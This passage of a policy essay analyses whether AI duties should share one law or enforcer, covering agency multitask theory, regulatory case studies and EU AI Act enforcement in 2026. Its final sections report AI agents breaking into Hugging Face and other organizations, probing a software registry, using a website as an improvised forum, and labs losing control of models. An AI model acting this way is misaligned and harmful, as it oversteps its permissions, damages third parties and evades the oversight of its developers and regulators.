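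On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and later that day passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50. The 99 to 1 count exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. But senators could not have shown their opposition so clearly with only a vote on the whole bill. The House, which held no separate vote on the moratorium, passed it as part of the bill.

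The moratorium would probably not have done better as a separate bill. It would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and its supporters never showed that they had them. In late 2025 they tried to add it to another large bill, the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out. The best protection for opponents of preemption was the right to force a separate vote on the provision. Opponents of a safety duty inside a larger bill could use the same right against it, unless the duty had majority support of its own.

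### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns

A single bill covering both catastrophic risk and everyday harms requires the people concerned about each to cooperate, and some of them see each other as rivals for attention. Critics of the focus on existential risk have argued that it distracts from discrimination and other problems that AI already causes. If they are right, a coalition would be hard to hold together, because any public attention one side won would be lost to the other.

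*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't make them less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

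Advocates of either cause can therefore campaign without much fear of reducing public concern about the other. The results also suggest that, in a joint bill, a catastrophic-risk provision might gain more from the popularity of measures against present harms than those measures would gain from it. Combining them would not help if the measures against present harms also brought fierce opponents, as the civil rights sections of Biden's order did.

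The experiments measured worry shortly after people had read a few headlines, not what legislators do over months of bargaining. Even if voters worry about two dangers at once, a committee with little time may be able to hold a hearing on only one. Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask people to choose between a combined bill and separate ones. An experiment that asked this and measured how strongly people opposed each part would show which of the two voting tables is closer to public opinion.

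## Choosing between one enforcer and several

A legislature can give all the duties in its bills to one agency or divide them among several, no matter how many bills it passes. Either way, officials with more duties than they can fully carry out have to decide how to divide their time.

### The multitask model

Economists have a standard model of how people divide effort between tasks when only some of the results are easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) introduced it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* using the example of a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill students in the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

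In the simplest version, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them:

1. The worker puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured one. The worker's personal cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an hour on either task is equally tiring.
2. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured output.
3. An extra hour on the measured task earns α, while an extra hour on the other task earns nothing. If α is above zero, the worker spends every hour on the measured task.
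4. The worker is willing to do both tasks only if both pay the same. The employer can't reward the unmeasured task, so α has to be zero.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best contract is a fixed wage if the employer can't do without an unmeasured task. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks.

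The result is less extreme when the two tasks don't compete so directly. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for the measured task is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. Suppose B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 5. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.4, the best reward is 3 − (5 × 0.4), or 1. If work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative. At −0.4, the best reward rises to 5.

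Handling complaints about biased software might take an AI enforcer's engineers away from testing models for dangerous abilities. But it might also teach them how a company's models fail, which would make the tests easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many tasks between two workers. In their model, one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other should get the easiest to monitor. The employer can then strongly reward the second worker without drawing effort away from the first worker's tasks. However, this part of the model assumes that the workers have identical skills and that doing one task never makes another easier, which excludes the main reasons for combining duties.

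### An agency with 70 staff

Government agencies rarely pay large bonuses, but their leaders still gain from results that legislators and journalists can count. Suppose an agency has 70 staff and two duties: resolving complaints about discriminatory AI systems, where anyone can count the closed cases, and preventing catastrophes, where success means that nothing happens. The invented numbers below show the public benefit of each additional ten staff.

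| Duty | 1st ten | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prevention | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best division is 30 people on complaints and 40 on prevention, for a total benefit of 24 + 33 = 57. If the legislature bases the agency's budget on closed complaints alone, the director has a reason to move all 70 people to complaints. That would reduce the total benefit to 34, although the agency's published statistics would improve.

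A director who gets some credit for prevention will divide staff better. If a point of prevention helps the director's career a fifth as much as a point of complaint work, the director will put 60 people on complaints and 10 on prevention, for a total benefit of 45.

The legislature could instead create a complaints agency with 30 staff and a prevention agency with 40. Rewarding the first for closing cases would then not draw staff away from the second. But the legislature still couldn't tell whether the 40 prevention staff were doing good work. Separation also means that legislators decide how to divide staff between the two duties when they write the budget. If they care mainly about visible results, they may give the prevention agency only ten staff.

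### When outsiders can't tell what an agency is trying to do

Officials also work hard to build a reputation that will get them promoted or hired elsewhere. In *The economics of career concerns, part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) modeled this motive and found that having several missions weakens it.

Suppose the agency closes few complaints in a year. Its director may be incompetent, or may have decided to spend the year on prevention. An observer who can't tell the difference learns little about the director's ability from the number of closed complaints, so the director gains less by raising it. The problem is worse when a mission is "fuzzy", meaning outsiders don't know exactly which missions the officials are pursuing. In the model, agencies with several missions therefore receive less autonomy.

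This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how much outsiders can see. An agency that published its priorities and its staff hours for each duty would remove some of the uncertainty. A single mission as vague as "make AI safe" would also leave outsiders guessing. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, treated unmeasurable goals and unclear weights on goals as common in public agencies.

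### How American agencies with mixed duties perform

In his 2012 dissertation *Structured to Fail?*, later a book, Christopher Carrigan tested whether regulators that also have other jobs perform worse. He took the ratings that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 federal programs between 2002 and 2008 and averaged them into scores for 144 agencies. The scores, from 0 to 100, measured how well programs met their goals.

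The 38 agencies that combined regulation with another function, such as collecting revenue or making grants, averaged 47.9, compared with 56.9 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and either the agencies' political leanings or the departments they belonged to.

These figures show only a correlation. Governments may combine functions because the work is complicated, and that complexity could lower the scores even if separate agencies did the work. The ratings also came from a Republican White House and favored agencies with more conservative reputations. Carrigan's adjustment for political leanings reduces some of that bias, but the ratings still aren't an independent measure of results.

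The scores within the mixed agencies fit the multitask model less well. If regulation usually lost out to the other functions, regulatory programs should have scored lower than the other programs, but they averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2. Both kinds of program may have suffered, or regulation may have lost out in some agencies and the other functions in the rest. Staff confusion explains part of the difference between mixed agencies and other agencies. In the mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere.

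Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programs also performed worse. The main reason appeared to be that they more often had to take conflicting positions toward the same people or companies, such as supporting an industry while restraining it.

An agency that both promotes the AI industry and polices it has conflicting goals. An agency that checks AI companies for both bias and weapons risk is restraining them in both cases, so Carrigan's findings give less reason to expect trouble, though the agency could still run short of staff.

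### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil in the Gulf of Mexico (*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, The Regulatory Review, 2011). A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the department would split the agency into three because its missions conflicted.

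Carrigan found little evidence that revenue collection had weakened safety regulation, even though strict safety rules could slow production and so reduce revenue. Separate divisions, largely in different states, handled the two functions. For most of the agency's history, Congress and its auditors criticized the revenue division, while the offshore division won awards. If the agency had been sacrificing safety to collect money, the revenue division should have been the more successful one.

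Critics also pointed out that the agency could keep some of the rent companies paid on leases. But this income came only from leases that weren't yet producing oil, so approving drilling quickly would have reduced it. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

A conflict between leasing and safety is more plausible, because one division handled both. But Carrigan attributes much of the agency's cooperative approach to presidents, Congress and a public that wanted more offshore oil. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure and might have had the same personal ties to the industry. Government investigators found that employees in the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals and hunting trips from companies. One employee said that most inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

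Offshore spills were at historically low levels until the agency's last year. That record could have meant that the agency was doing well, or that a serious problem had not yet caused an accident. A prevention agency for AI would have the same difficulty interpreting a low accident rate, whether or not it had other duties.

The agency's origins also show that separation has risks. Before 1982, two Interior Department agencies shared offshore leasing and supervision, and they sometimes duplicated work and sometimes left it undone. The government combined the tasks in 1982 to solve that problem, then separated them again in 2010.

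### Older duties at the Coast Guard

The US Coast Guard is an example of an existing agency that suddenly got more work. It rescues people at sea, enforces fishing rules, inspects ships and responds to oil spills. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, it also had to escort ships into port and guard against further attacks. In 2003 it moved into the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which combined 22 existing agencies.

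Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argued in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that giving the agencies merged into the Department of Homeland Security new security duties without extra budgets forced them to take resources from their older duties. They thought President George W. Bush supported such a large department partly for that reason. They cited his pledge that the merger would not raise overall spending, but left it to historians to determine how far the White House had planned to weaken the older duties.

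Cuéllar (2007), in *Running Aground*, cited figures from a senator's office on how many hours the Coast Guard's boats, cutters and aircraft spent on each task. Compared with the period before the attacks, hours fell by about a third for protecting fish and other marine life, 43% for marine safety and 64% for environmental protection.

Comparing one agency before and after a change gives better evidence than comparing very different agencies. But these declines began before the move to DHS was complete, so the new department can't have caused all of them. The attacks changed the country's priorities, and an independent environmental agency might have lost money too. The timing would fit if urgent new duties took the boats and aircraft first and the merger later made the new priorities harder to reverse.

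Total hours on the older duties did recover. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) reported that hours on non-security missions were about 10% above their level before the attacks, while security hours were about 91% above it. The law that created DHS prohibited large cuts to any of the Coast Guard's missions, which may have helped. The auditors did not verify the Coast Guard's figures, and the total hides large differences between missions.

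Coast Guard boats and aircraft spent 2,949 hours on environmental protection in the 2009 fiscal year. That rose to 29,039 hours in 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon spill, and fell to 4,682 in 2011. These figures leave out office work and inspections that don't need a boat or aircraft. They do show that resources can move quickly to a neglected duty after a disaster and leave soon afterward.

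The Coast Guard also shows that everyday duties don't always push out the prevention of rare disasters. Large terrorist attacks are rare, yet preventing them was the duty that gained the most.

### How overloaded agencies decide what to neglect

Political scientists use the term policy triage for what happens when an overloaded agency carries out some duties and neglects or delays others. Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and Dionys Zink developed the idea in *How policy growth affects policy implementation* (2024). Governments tend to add policies faster than they add the staff to implement them. Agencies with growing workloads neglect or delay fewer duties when politicians can't easily blame them for failures, when the agencies can successfully ask for more resources, and when their staff are committed enough to absorb the extra work.

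This research relies heavily on interviews with officials, who know what they have stopped doing but also have an interest in saying they need more money. It is better evidence of how triage happens than of how much triage a new law causes.

American gun regulation shows why the cause can be hard to isolate. Cuéllar reports that the federal firearms agency inspected 54.7% of licensed dealers in 1969 but only 4.8% in 1998. During that time, the agency began tracing guns from crime scenes and came under pressure to help with more prosecutions. But the number of dealers also grew, from about 152,000 in 1973 to about 251,000 in 1994, while the number of inspectors fell slightly, from 826 to 800. Even an agency with no other duties would have inspected a smaller share of dealers.

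Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) argues that agencies with several goals will consistently underperform on those that are hard to measure and conflict with goals that are easier to measure. The US Forest Service, for example, can measure timber sales more easily than forest health. Biber's evidence comes from case studies, and politics could explain some of the results, since timber companies and the towns that depended on them also lobbied for logging.

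One response is to let a second agency check the first without taking over its work. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before approving projects that may harm a protected species. A legislature could similarly require an AI enforcer to get a separate safety body's opinion before dropping an investigation into a dangerous model. That would make neglect more visible, though the second body would need its own experts.

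Triage can also protect the most serious cases. In 2022 The Guardian reported that England's Environment Agency had told staff to ignore reports of low-impact pollution because it lacked the money to investigate them. An AI agency that ranked its work by possible harm would drop minor complaints before tests for biological weapons, but one that ranked it by the number of people waiting for an answer would drop the tests first.

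### The case for a single agency

Combining duties makes most sense when they require the same knowledge. Few people can test the most capable AI models, and companies can pay them far more than a government can. The same engineer may be able to test a model for both biased answers and hacking ability. Two agencies would have to compete for that engineer or each hire someone less skilled.

Another reason to give one agency several functions is that information gathered for one can help with another. In 2010, Congress debated whether the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, should keep supervising banks. According to Carrigan, the Fed's leaders argued that contact with banks provided data that helped it set interest rates and lend in emergencies. Opponents replied that a central bank might hide its own mistakes by protecting weak banks. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but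 moved consumer protection from several regulators to a new bureau.

A single agency can also leave fewer gaps. If a chatbot gives a teenager instructions for making a poison, a consumer agency and a weapons agency might each expect the other to act. The director of a single agency can assign the case and settle conflicts between duties, such as when a company wants to delete personal data that safety investigators need.

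In Carrigan's formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), competing missions make an agency's priorities less clear and harm its performance, but combining them can still be better than separating them if the underlying tasks require coordination. The choice therefore depends on how often the people doing the two jobs need each other's help. Model testers might need to work with complaint investigators weekly, but probably not with officials who regulate the water use of data centers.

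Separate divisions within one agency are a compromise. They can protect a weaker duty from a stronger one, as the offshore regulator's revenue division did, but they bring back some of the coordination problems of separate agencies. In 2007 a review of that regulator called for more teams that worked across its internal boundaries and for computer systems that could exchange data.

### Twin peaks in financial regulation

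Financial regulation offers a long-running test of giving each target its own regulator. In 1995 Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, proposed a "twin peaks" system, in which one regulator would keep banks and insurers from collapsing and another would protect customers from unfair treatment. The first duty resembles preventing AI catastrophes, because failures are rare and very damaging. The second resembles enforcing discrimination law, because individual victims can complain.

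Britain first assigned both duties to one regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), starting in 2001. The crisis of 2007 and 2008 exposed how little attention it had paid to the soundness of banks. According to its own 2011 report on the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland, only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board considered between January 2006 and July 2007 related to bank soundness. This is close to what the multitask model predicts. But politicians had also urged the FSA to regulate banks with a light touch, and few regulators anywhere expected the crisis. Britain replaced the FSA with two regulators in 2013.

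Australia adopted twin peaks in 1998, and none of its banks failed in the crisis, but it also benefited from Chinese demand for its minerals and from government guarantees for its banks. The Netherlands had also separated the two duties before the crisis, yet in 2008 its government had to buy the Dutch operations of the bank Fortis and support ING with €10 billion. Separation therefore seems not to be enough to prevent a banking crisis, and we can't tell from these two cases how much it helped Australia.

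Separate regulators have made serious mistakes on their own subjects too. HIH, an Australian insurer, collapsed in 2001, three years after the country created a regulator to prevent such failures. A royal commission criticized that regulator's slow response but did not blame it for the collapse. In 2019 another royal commission found that Australia's conduct regulator had been too willing to negotiate with banks that broke the law instead of taking them to court. The commission still recommended keeping the "twin peaks" model of two separate regulators.

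In Britain, the investment company London Capital & Finance failed in 2019, owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people. An official investigation found that the conduct regulator had mishandled warnings about the company, partly because staff paid too little attention to business outside their formal authority. That regulator had no duty to prevent the collapse of large banks, so a competing duty of that kind can't explain why it mishandled the warnings.

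Twin peaks also needs a rule for conflicts between the two regulators. A large fine could protect customers by deterring misconduct but weaken a fragile bank. British law lets the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks block an action by the conduct regulator if it would threaten financial stability. Lawmakers who divided AI enforcement would need a similar rule if, for example, a civil rights agency wanted a company to publish test results that a safety agency considered dangerous.

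Under twin peaks, each duty has its own regulator, which can't excuse neglecting that duty by pointing to the other duty. The system's record does not show that separate regulators consistently outperform combined ones, partly because countries that choose different systems also differ in their banks, economies and politics.

### Which AI duties would lose

An overloaded agency is most likely to neglect a duty if the results are hard to count, nobody complains about the neglect, and the duty conflicts with something the agency's leaders want more. Duties to reduce catastrophic risk often meet the first two conditions. A company whose model is slightly too dangerous may harm nobody for years, so no victim complains to the agency or a legislator.

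Suppose a budget cut reduces the invented agency's staff from 70 to 50. The best division would now be 20 people on complaints and 30 on prevention. But a director who gets only a fifth as much credit for prevention will put all 50 on complaints. Before the cut, that director had 60 people on complaints and ten on prevention, so each duty loses ten people and prevention is left with no staff.

Now suppose an AI system causes a disaster elsewhere, and the director then gets twice as much credit for prevention as for complaint work with the same public benefit. The director will put 40 of the 50 people on prevention and 10 on complaints. That is more prevention than the public interest requires, and this time people with complaints about biased software have to wait.

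Catastrophic risk also suits enforcement by a small team because only a few companies train the most capable models. The team could read every safety framework and speak to every developer regularly. By contrast, biased hiring software may be in use at thousands of employers, and no agency could inspect them all. But a small team is easier to reassign, and staff who deal with the same few companies for years may become too close to them, as some offshore inspectors did.

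An agency's other duties also affect how well it can enforce a new one. An agency that polices AI fraud may be a good choice for preventing catastrophes, because both jobs need people who can test models. An agency whose leaders want domestic companies to release models quickly may do the job badly. The EU's AI Office, which oversees both systemic-risk and copyright duties, has to divide its staff between subjects that draw complaints from very different groups.

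Unless the law reserves staff for it, a catastrophic-risk duty in an agency with many duties is most likely to lose resources during a long period without serious incidents, and may gain more than its share after a serious incident. Yearly figures on staff hours per duty would show whether this was happening. Figures from several quiet years would be more informative than those from the year after a disaster, when almost any agency would be paying attention.

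## Judging a bundled law: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses all four recurring targets in one statute, but its duties have different starting dates and enforcers. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing some duties and leaving others unchanged. The Act therefore offers a rare chance to see what happens to a catastrophic-risk provision in a broad law after the law passes.

### Which parts serve which targets

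The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, but the negotiators agreed on binding rules that December.

| Part of the Act | Main target | Instruments | Enforcer |
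|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Preventing manipulation, discrimination and intrusive surveillance | Bans | Mostly national authorities |
| High-risk systems (Articles 6–27) | Product safety and reducing discrimination | Risk management, data checks, human oversight | Mostly national authorities |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Countering disinformation and deception | Notices, labels, machine-readable marks | National authorities and the AI Office |
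| All general-purpose models (Article 53) | Copyright and information for other companies | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | AI Office |
| Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Preventing catastrophes and other large-scale harms | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | AI Office |
| Energy (Articles 40, 53 and 95) | Limiting environmental damage | Records of energy use, technical standards, voluntary codes | AI Office, for the records |

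High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan, and AI that keeps products such as lifts and toys safe. An independent body checks some of these systems for compliance before they are sold. After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

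The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that EU institutions use.

The Act's environmental provisions are weak, and none of them limits energy consumption. The developer of a general-purpose model must record the model's energy use but has to show the record only to authorities that ask for it. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The Act also provides for technical standards on energy use and encourages voluntary codes on sustainability. The environmental row in Tinbergen's table of effects would therefore be almost all zeros.

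For the other targets, the division of work roughly follows Mundell's assignment principle. The AI Office deals with the few companies that train the most capable models, and national authorities deal with the many employers, banks and schools that use AI.

The fines don't rise with the size of the possible harm. A company that uses a prohibited practice risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The maximum fine for failing to reduce a systemic risk is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. But the AI Office can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, which could cost far more than the fine.

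### How the Code of Practice separates the targets

Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risk, a term broad enough to cover discrimination and disinformation as well as weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, lists the risks to assess under that term. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than a thousand participants commented.

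The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way. They can also expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. A company can accept the safety chapter without accepting the rest, so the code separates issues that the law bundles together.

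The safety chapter is also much more specific than Article 55. One of its commitments, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The company must then give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

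The code's drafters disagreed with legislators and civil society groups about which risks companies should have to assess. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among these risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies could consider risks to fundamental rights but did not have to assess them. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that legislators had already agreed on. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting process that month because it thought the code neglected the threat to reliable information.

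The case for a shorter list was partly practical. A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make weapons, but whether a model discriminates often depends on how an employer or bank uses it. The Act's rules on high-risk systems already cover many of those uses.

The final code was a compromise. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones to pursue. The European Commission still takes a broad view of the law. When enforcement began, its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights alongside those four risks.

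Because the code's chapters could be signed separately, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter in July 2025 and criticized the copyright rules as overreach. If the code had been a single document, xAI would have had to accept rules it disliked or reject safety commitments it was willing to make. This resembles the earlier voting example, in which two proposals pass separately but fail together.

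Meta refused to sign any of the chapters, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Splitting the code into chapters therefore gained one company's signature on the safety chapter, but not Meta's. Neither company's decision changed its duties under Article 55, so the episode is better evidence about voluntary cooperation than about enforcement.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

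The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, in November 2025. The final text was in force by the end of July 2026. Its largest change postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. AI that is part of a regulated product has until August 2, 2028, a year later than before.

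The delay will last longer for some products. A stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it afterward, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer could therefore keep using older hiring software for years without those protections. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

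Other amendments narrowed the high-risk rules. Machinery is no longer directly subject to them, although the Commission can add similar requirements under machinery law. If the rules for medical devices, toys or lifts already contain equivalent AI requirements, the Commission can limit how the Act applies to those products (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, 2026).

Not every change loosened the Act. Legislators made it easier for companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026, after a scandal early that year over sexualized images of real people that users had created with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

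The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. Developers' duties had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. The original Act already gave developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

The amendments also gave the AI Office more work. It now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and banking. The Office also gained clearer powers to inspect companies and can recover its costs when it finds a violation.

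### Why the systemic-risk duties kept their dates

The systemic-risk duties may have survived because they had their own dates and their own enforcer. Legislators could postpone the high-risk chapter without changing them, and the AI Office did not have to wait for national governments. If so, duties that shared a date or an enforcer with the high-risk chapter should have been more likely to be postponed with it.

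| Duty | Original start | Main enforcer | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | National authorities | Date kept, new bans added |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | AI Office | Date kept |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | AI Office | Date kept |
| Transparency | August 2026 | National authorities | Date kept, with extra time for marking content from existing systems |
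| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | National authorities | Moved to December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | August 2027 | National authorities | Moved to August 2028 |

The table, which shows the main enforcers before the amendments, gives the explanation only limited support. The power to enforce the general-purpose rules was due to begin on the same day as the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, so a separate date can't explain why that power kept its start date. The transparency duties had the same date and main enforcers as those high-risk duties, yet they mostly kept their date too.

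Missing technical standards fit the pattern better. Companies needed standards to know how to meet the high-risk requirements, and Orrick reports that the difficulty of producing them contributed to the delay. The Commission's original proposal tied the length of the delay to when standards were ready, though legislators later chose fixed dates. Developers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice, and makers of synthetic content had a transparency code.

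In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk and general-purpose rules. The Commission refused at first, then in November proposed delaying only the high-risk rules. By then the general-purpose duties had applied for three months, and suspending a duty already in force is harder to defend than postponing one that has not yet taken effect. The early starting date may therefore have helped keep the general-purpose rules from being delayed, even though the powers to enforce them came later.

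Concern about powerful models probably did not lead the Commission to spare the rules for general-purpose AI in its proposal. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, five months after the proposal. The announcement could still have made legislators less willing to weaken those rules in the remaining negotiations.

Separate chapters made it easy to postpone one set of duties and not another. But the transparency duties suggest that duties didn't need a separate enforcer to avoid postponement, and the shortage of standards explains more of why some were postponed and others weren't. A statute containing only the high-risk duties would have faced the same shortage.

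### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers have three levels. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly, including through access to the source code, and Article 93 lets it order a company to make changes. Even if its model is safe, a company that ignores a demand for information or blocks an evaluation faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to reduce a systemic risk.

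The Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can also accept a company's offer to reduce a risk and make that commitment legally binding, as the Commission does in competition cases. Binding commitments could reduce a risk faster than a long court case, but only if they are specific enough to check.

The first formal demands went out on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the Commission had already used its new powers that week, so the date of August 29 given in some accounts can't be right.

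The Commission asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

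That number doesn't show that copyright took priority over safety. Copyright duties apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, while safety duties apply to only a few. Virkkunen also said the Commission had not sent safety questions to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them.

The previous month's hacking incidents had put the AI Office under pressure. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Brando Benifei, who had led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a corporate blog post" and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026) reported the complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

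According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official disputed this account on July 31, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organizations, had both informed the Commission before going public. The official was in a better position to know than Benifei but also had a reason to defend the Commission. Neither account establishes how much warning the Commission had. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before without knowing whose model was responsible, so OpenAI could have told the Commission before publishing its own blog post but after the attack was public.

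OpenAI's later reporting gives more reason for concern. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

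These omissions may not have broken the law, because the Act doesn't clearly define a serious incident. But they show the limits of relying on companies to report their own failures. An enforcer with more staff might find more incidents itself, but it would still need a clear definition to act on what it found.

On October 9 the AI Office's Scientific Panel of independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked, among other things, whether the companies tested models in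 environments the models could not escape.

By early December, after four months of enforcement, the Commission had announced no fines under these rules, which is little evidence of weak enforcement. Christoph notes that when the EU began enforcing its rules for very large online platforms in August 2023, it opened its first formal proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers and followed up when voluntary answers were inadequate.

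National enforcement has been slower. EU countries had to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 in March 2026. Some governments may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities. In August 2026 the Commission was still reminding governments to name authorities and fund them properly.

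A country without a working authority can't reliably enforce the bans or labeling rules. The lack of an authority has less effect on discrimination by high-risk systems for now, because most duties for those systems don't begin until December 2027. Under the Act, enforcement has been weaker for everyday harms than for the systemic-risk duties, which have an enforcer that doesn't depend on 27 governments.

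### How many people work on systemic risk

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in the months before enforcement began that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff.

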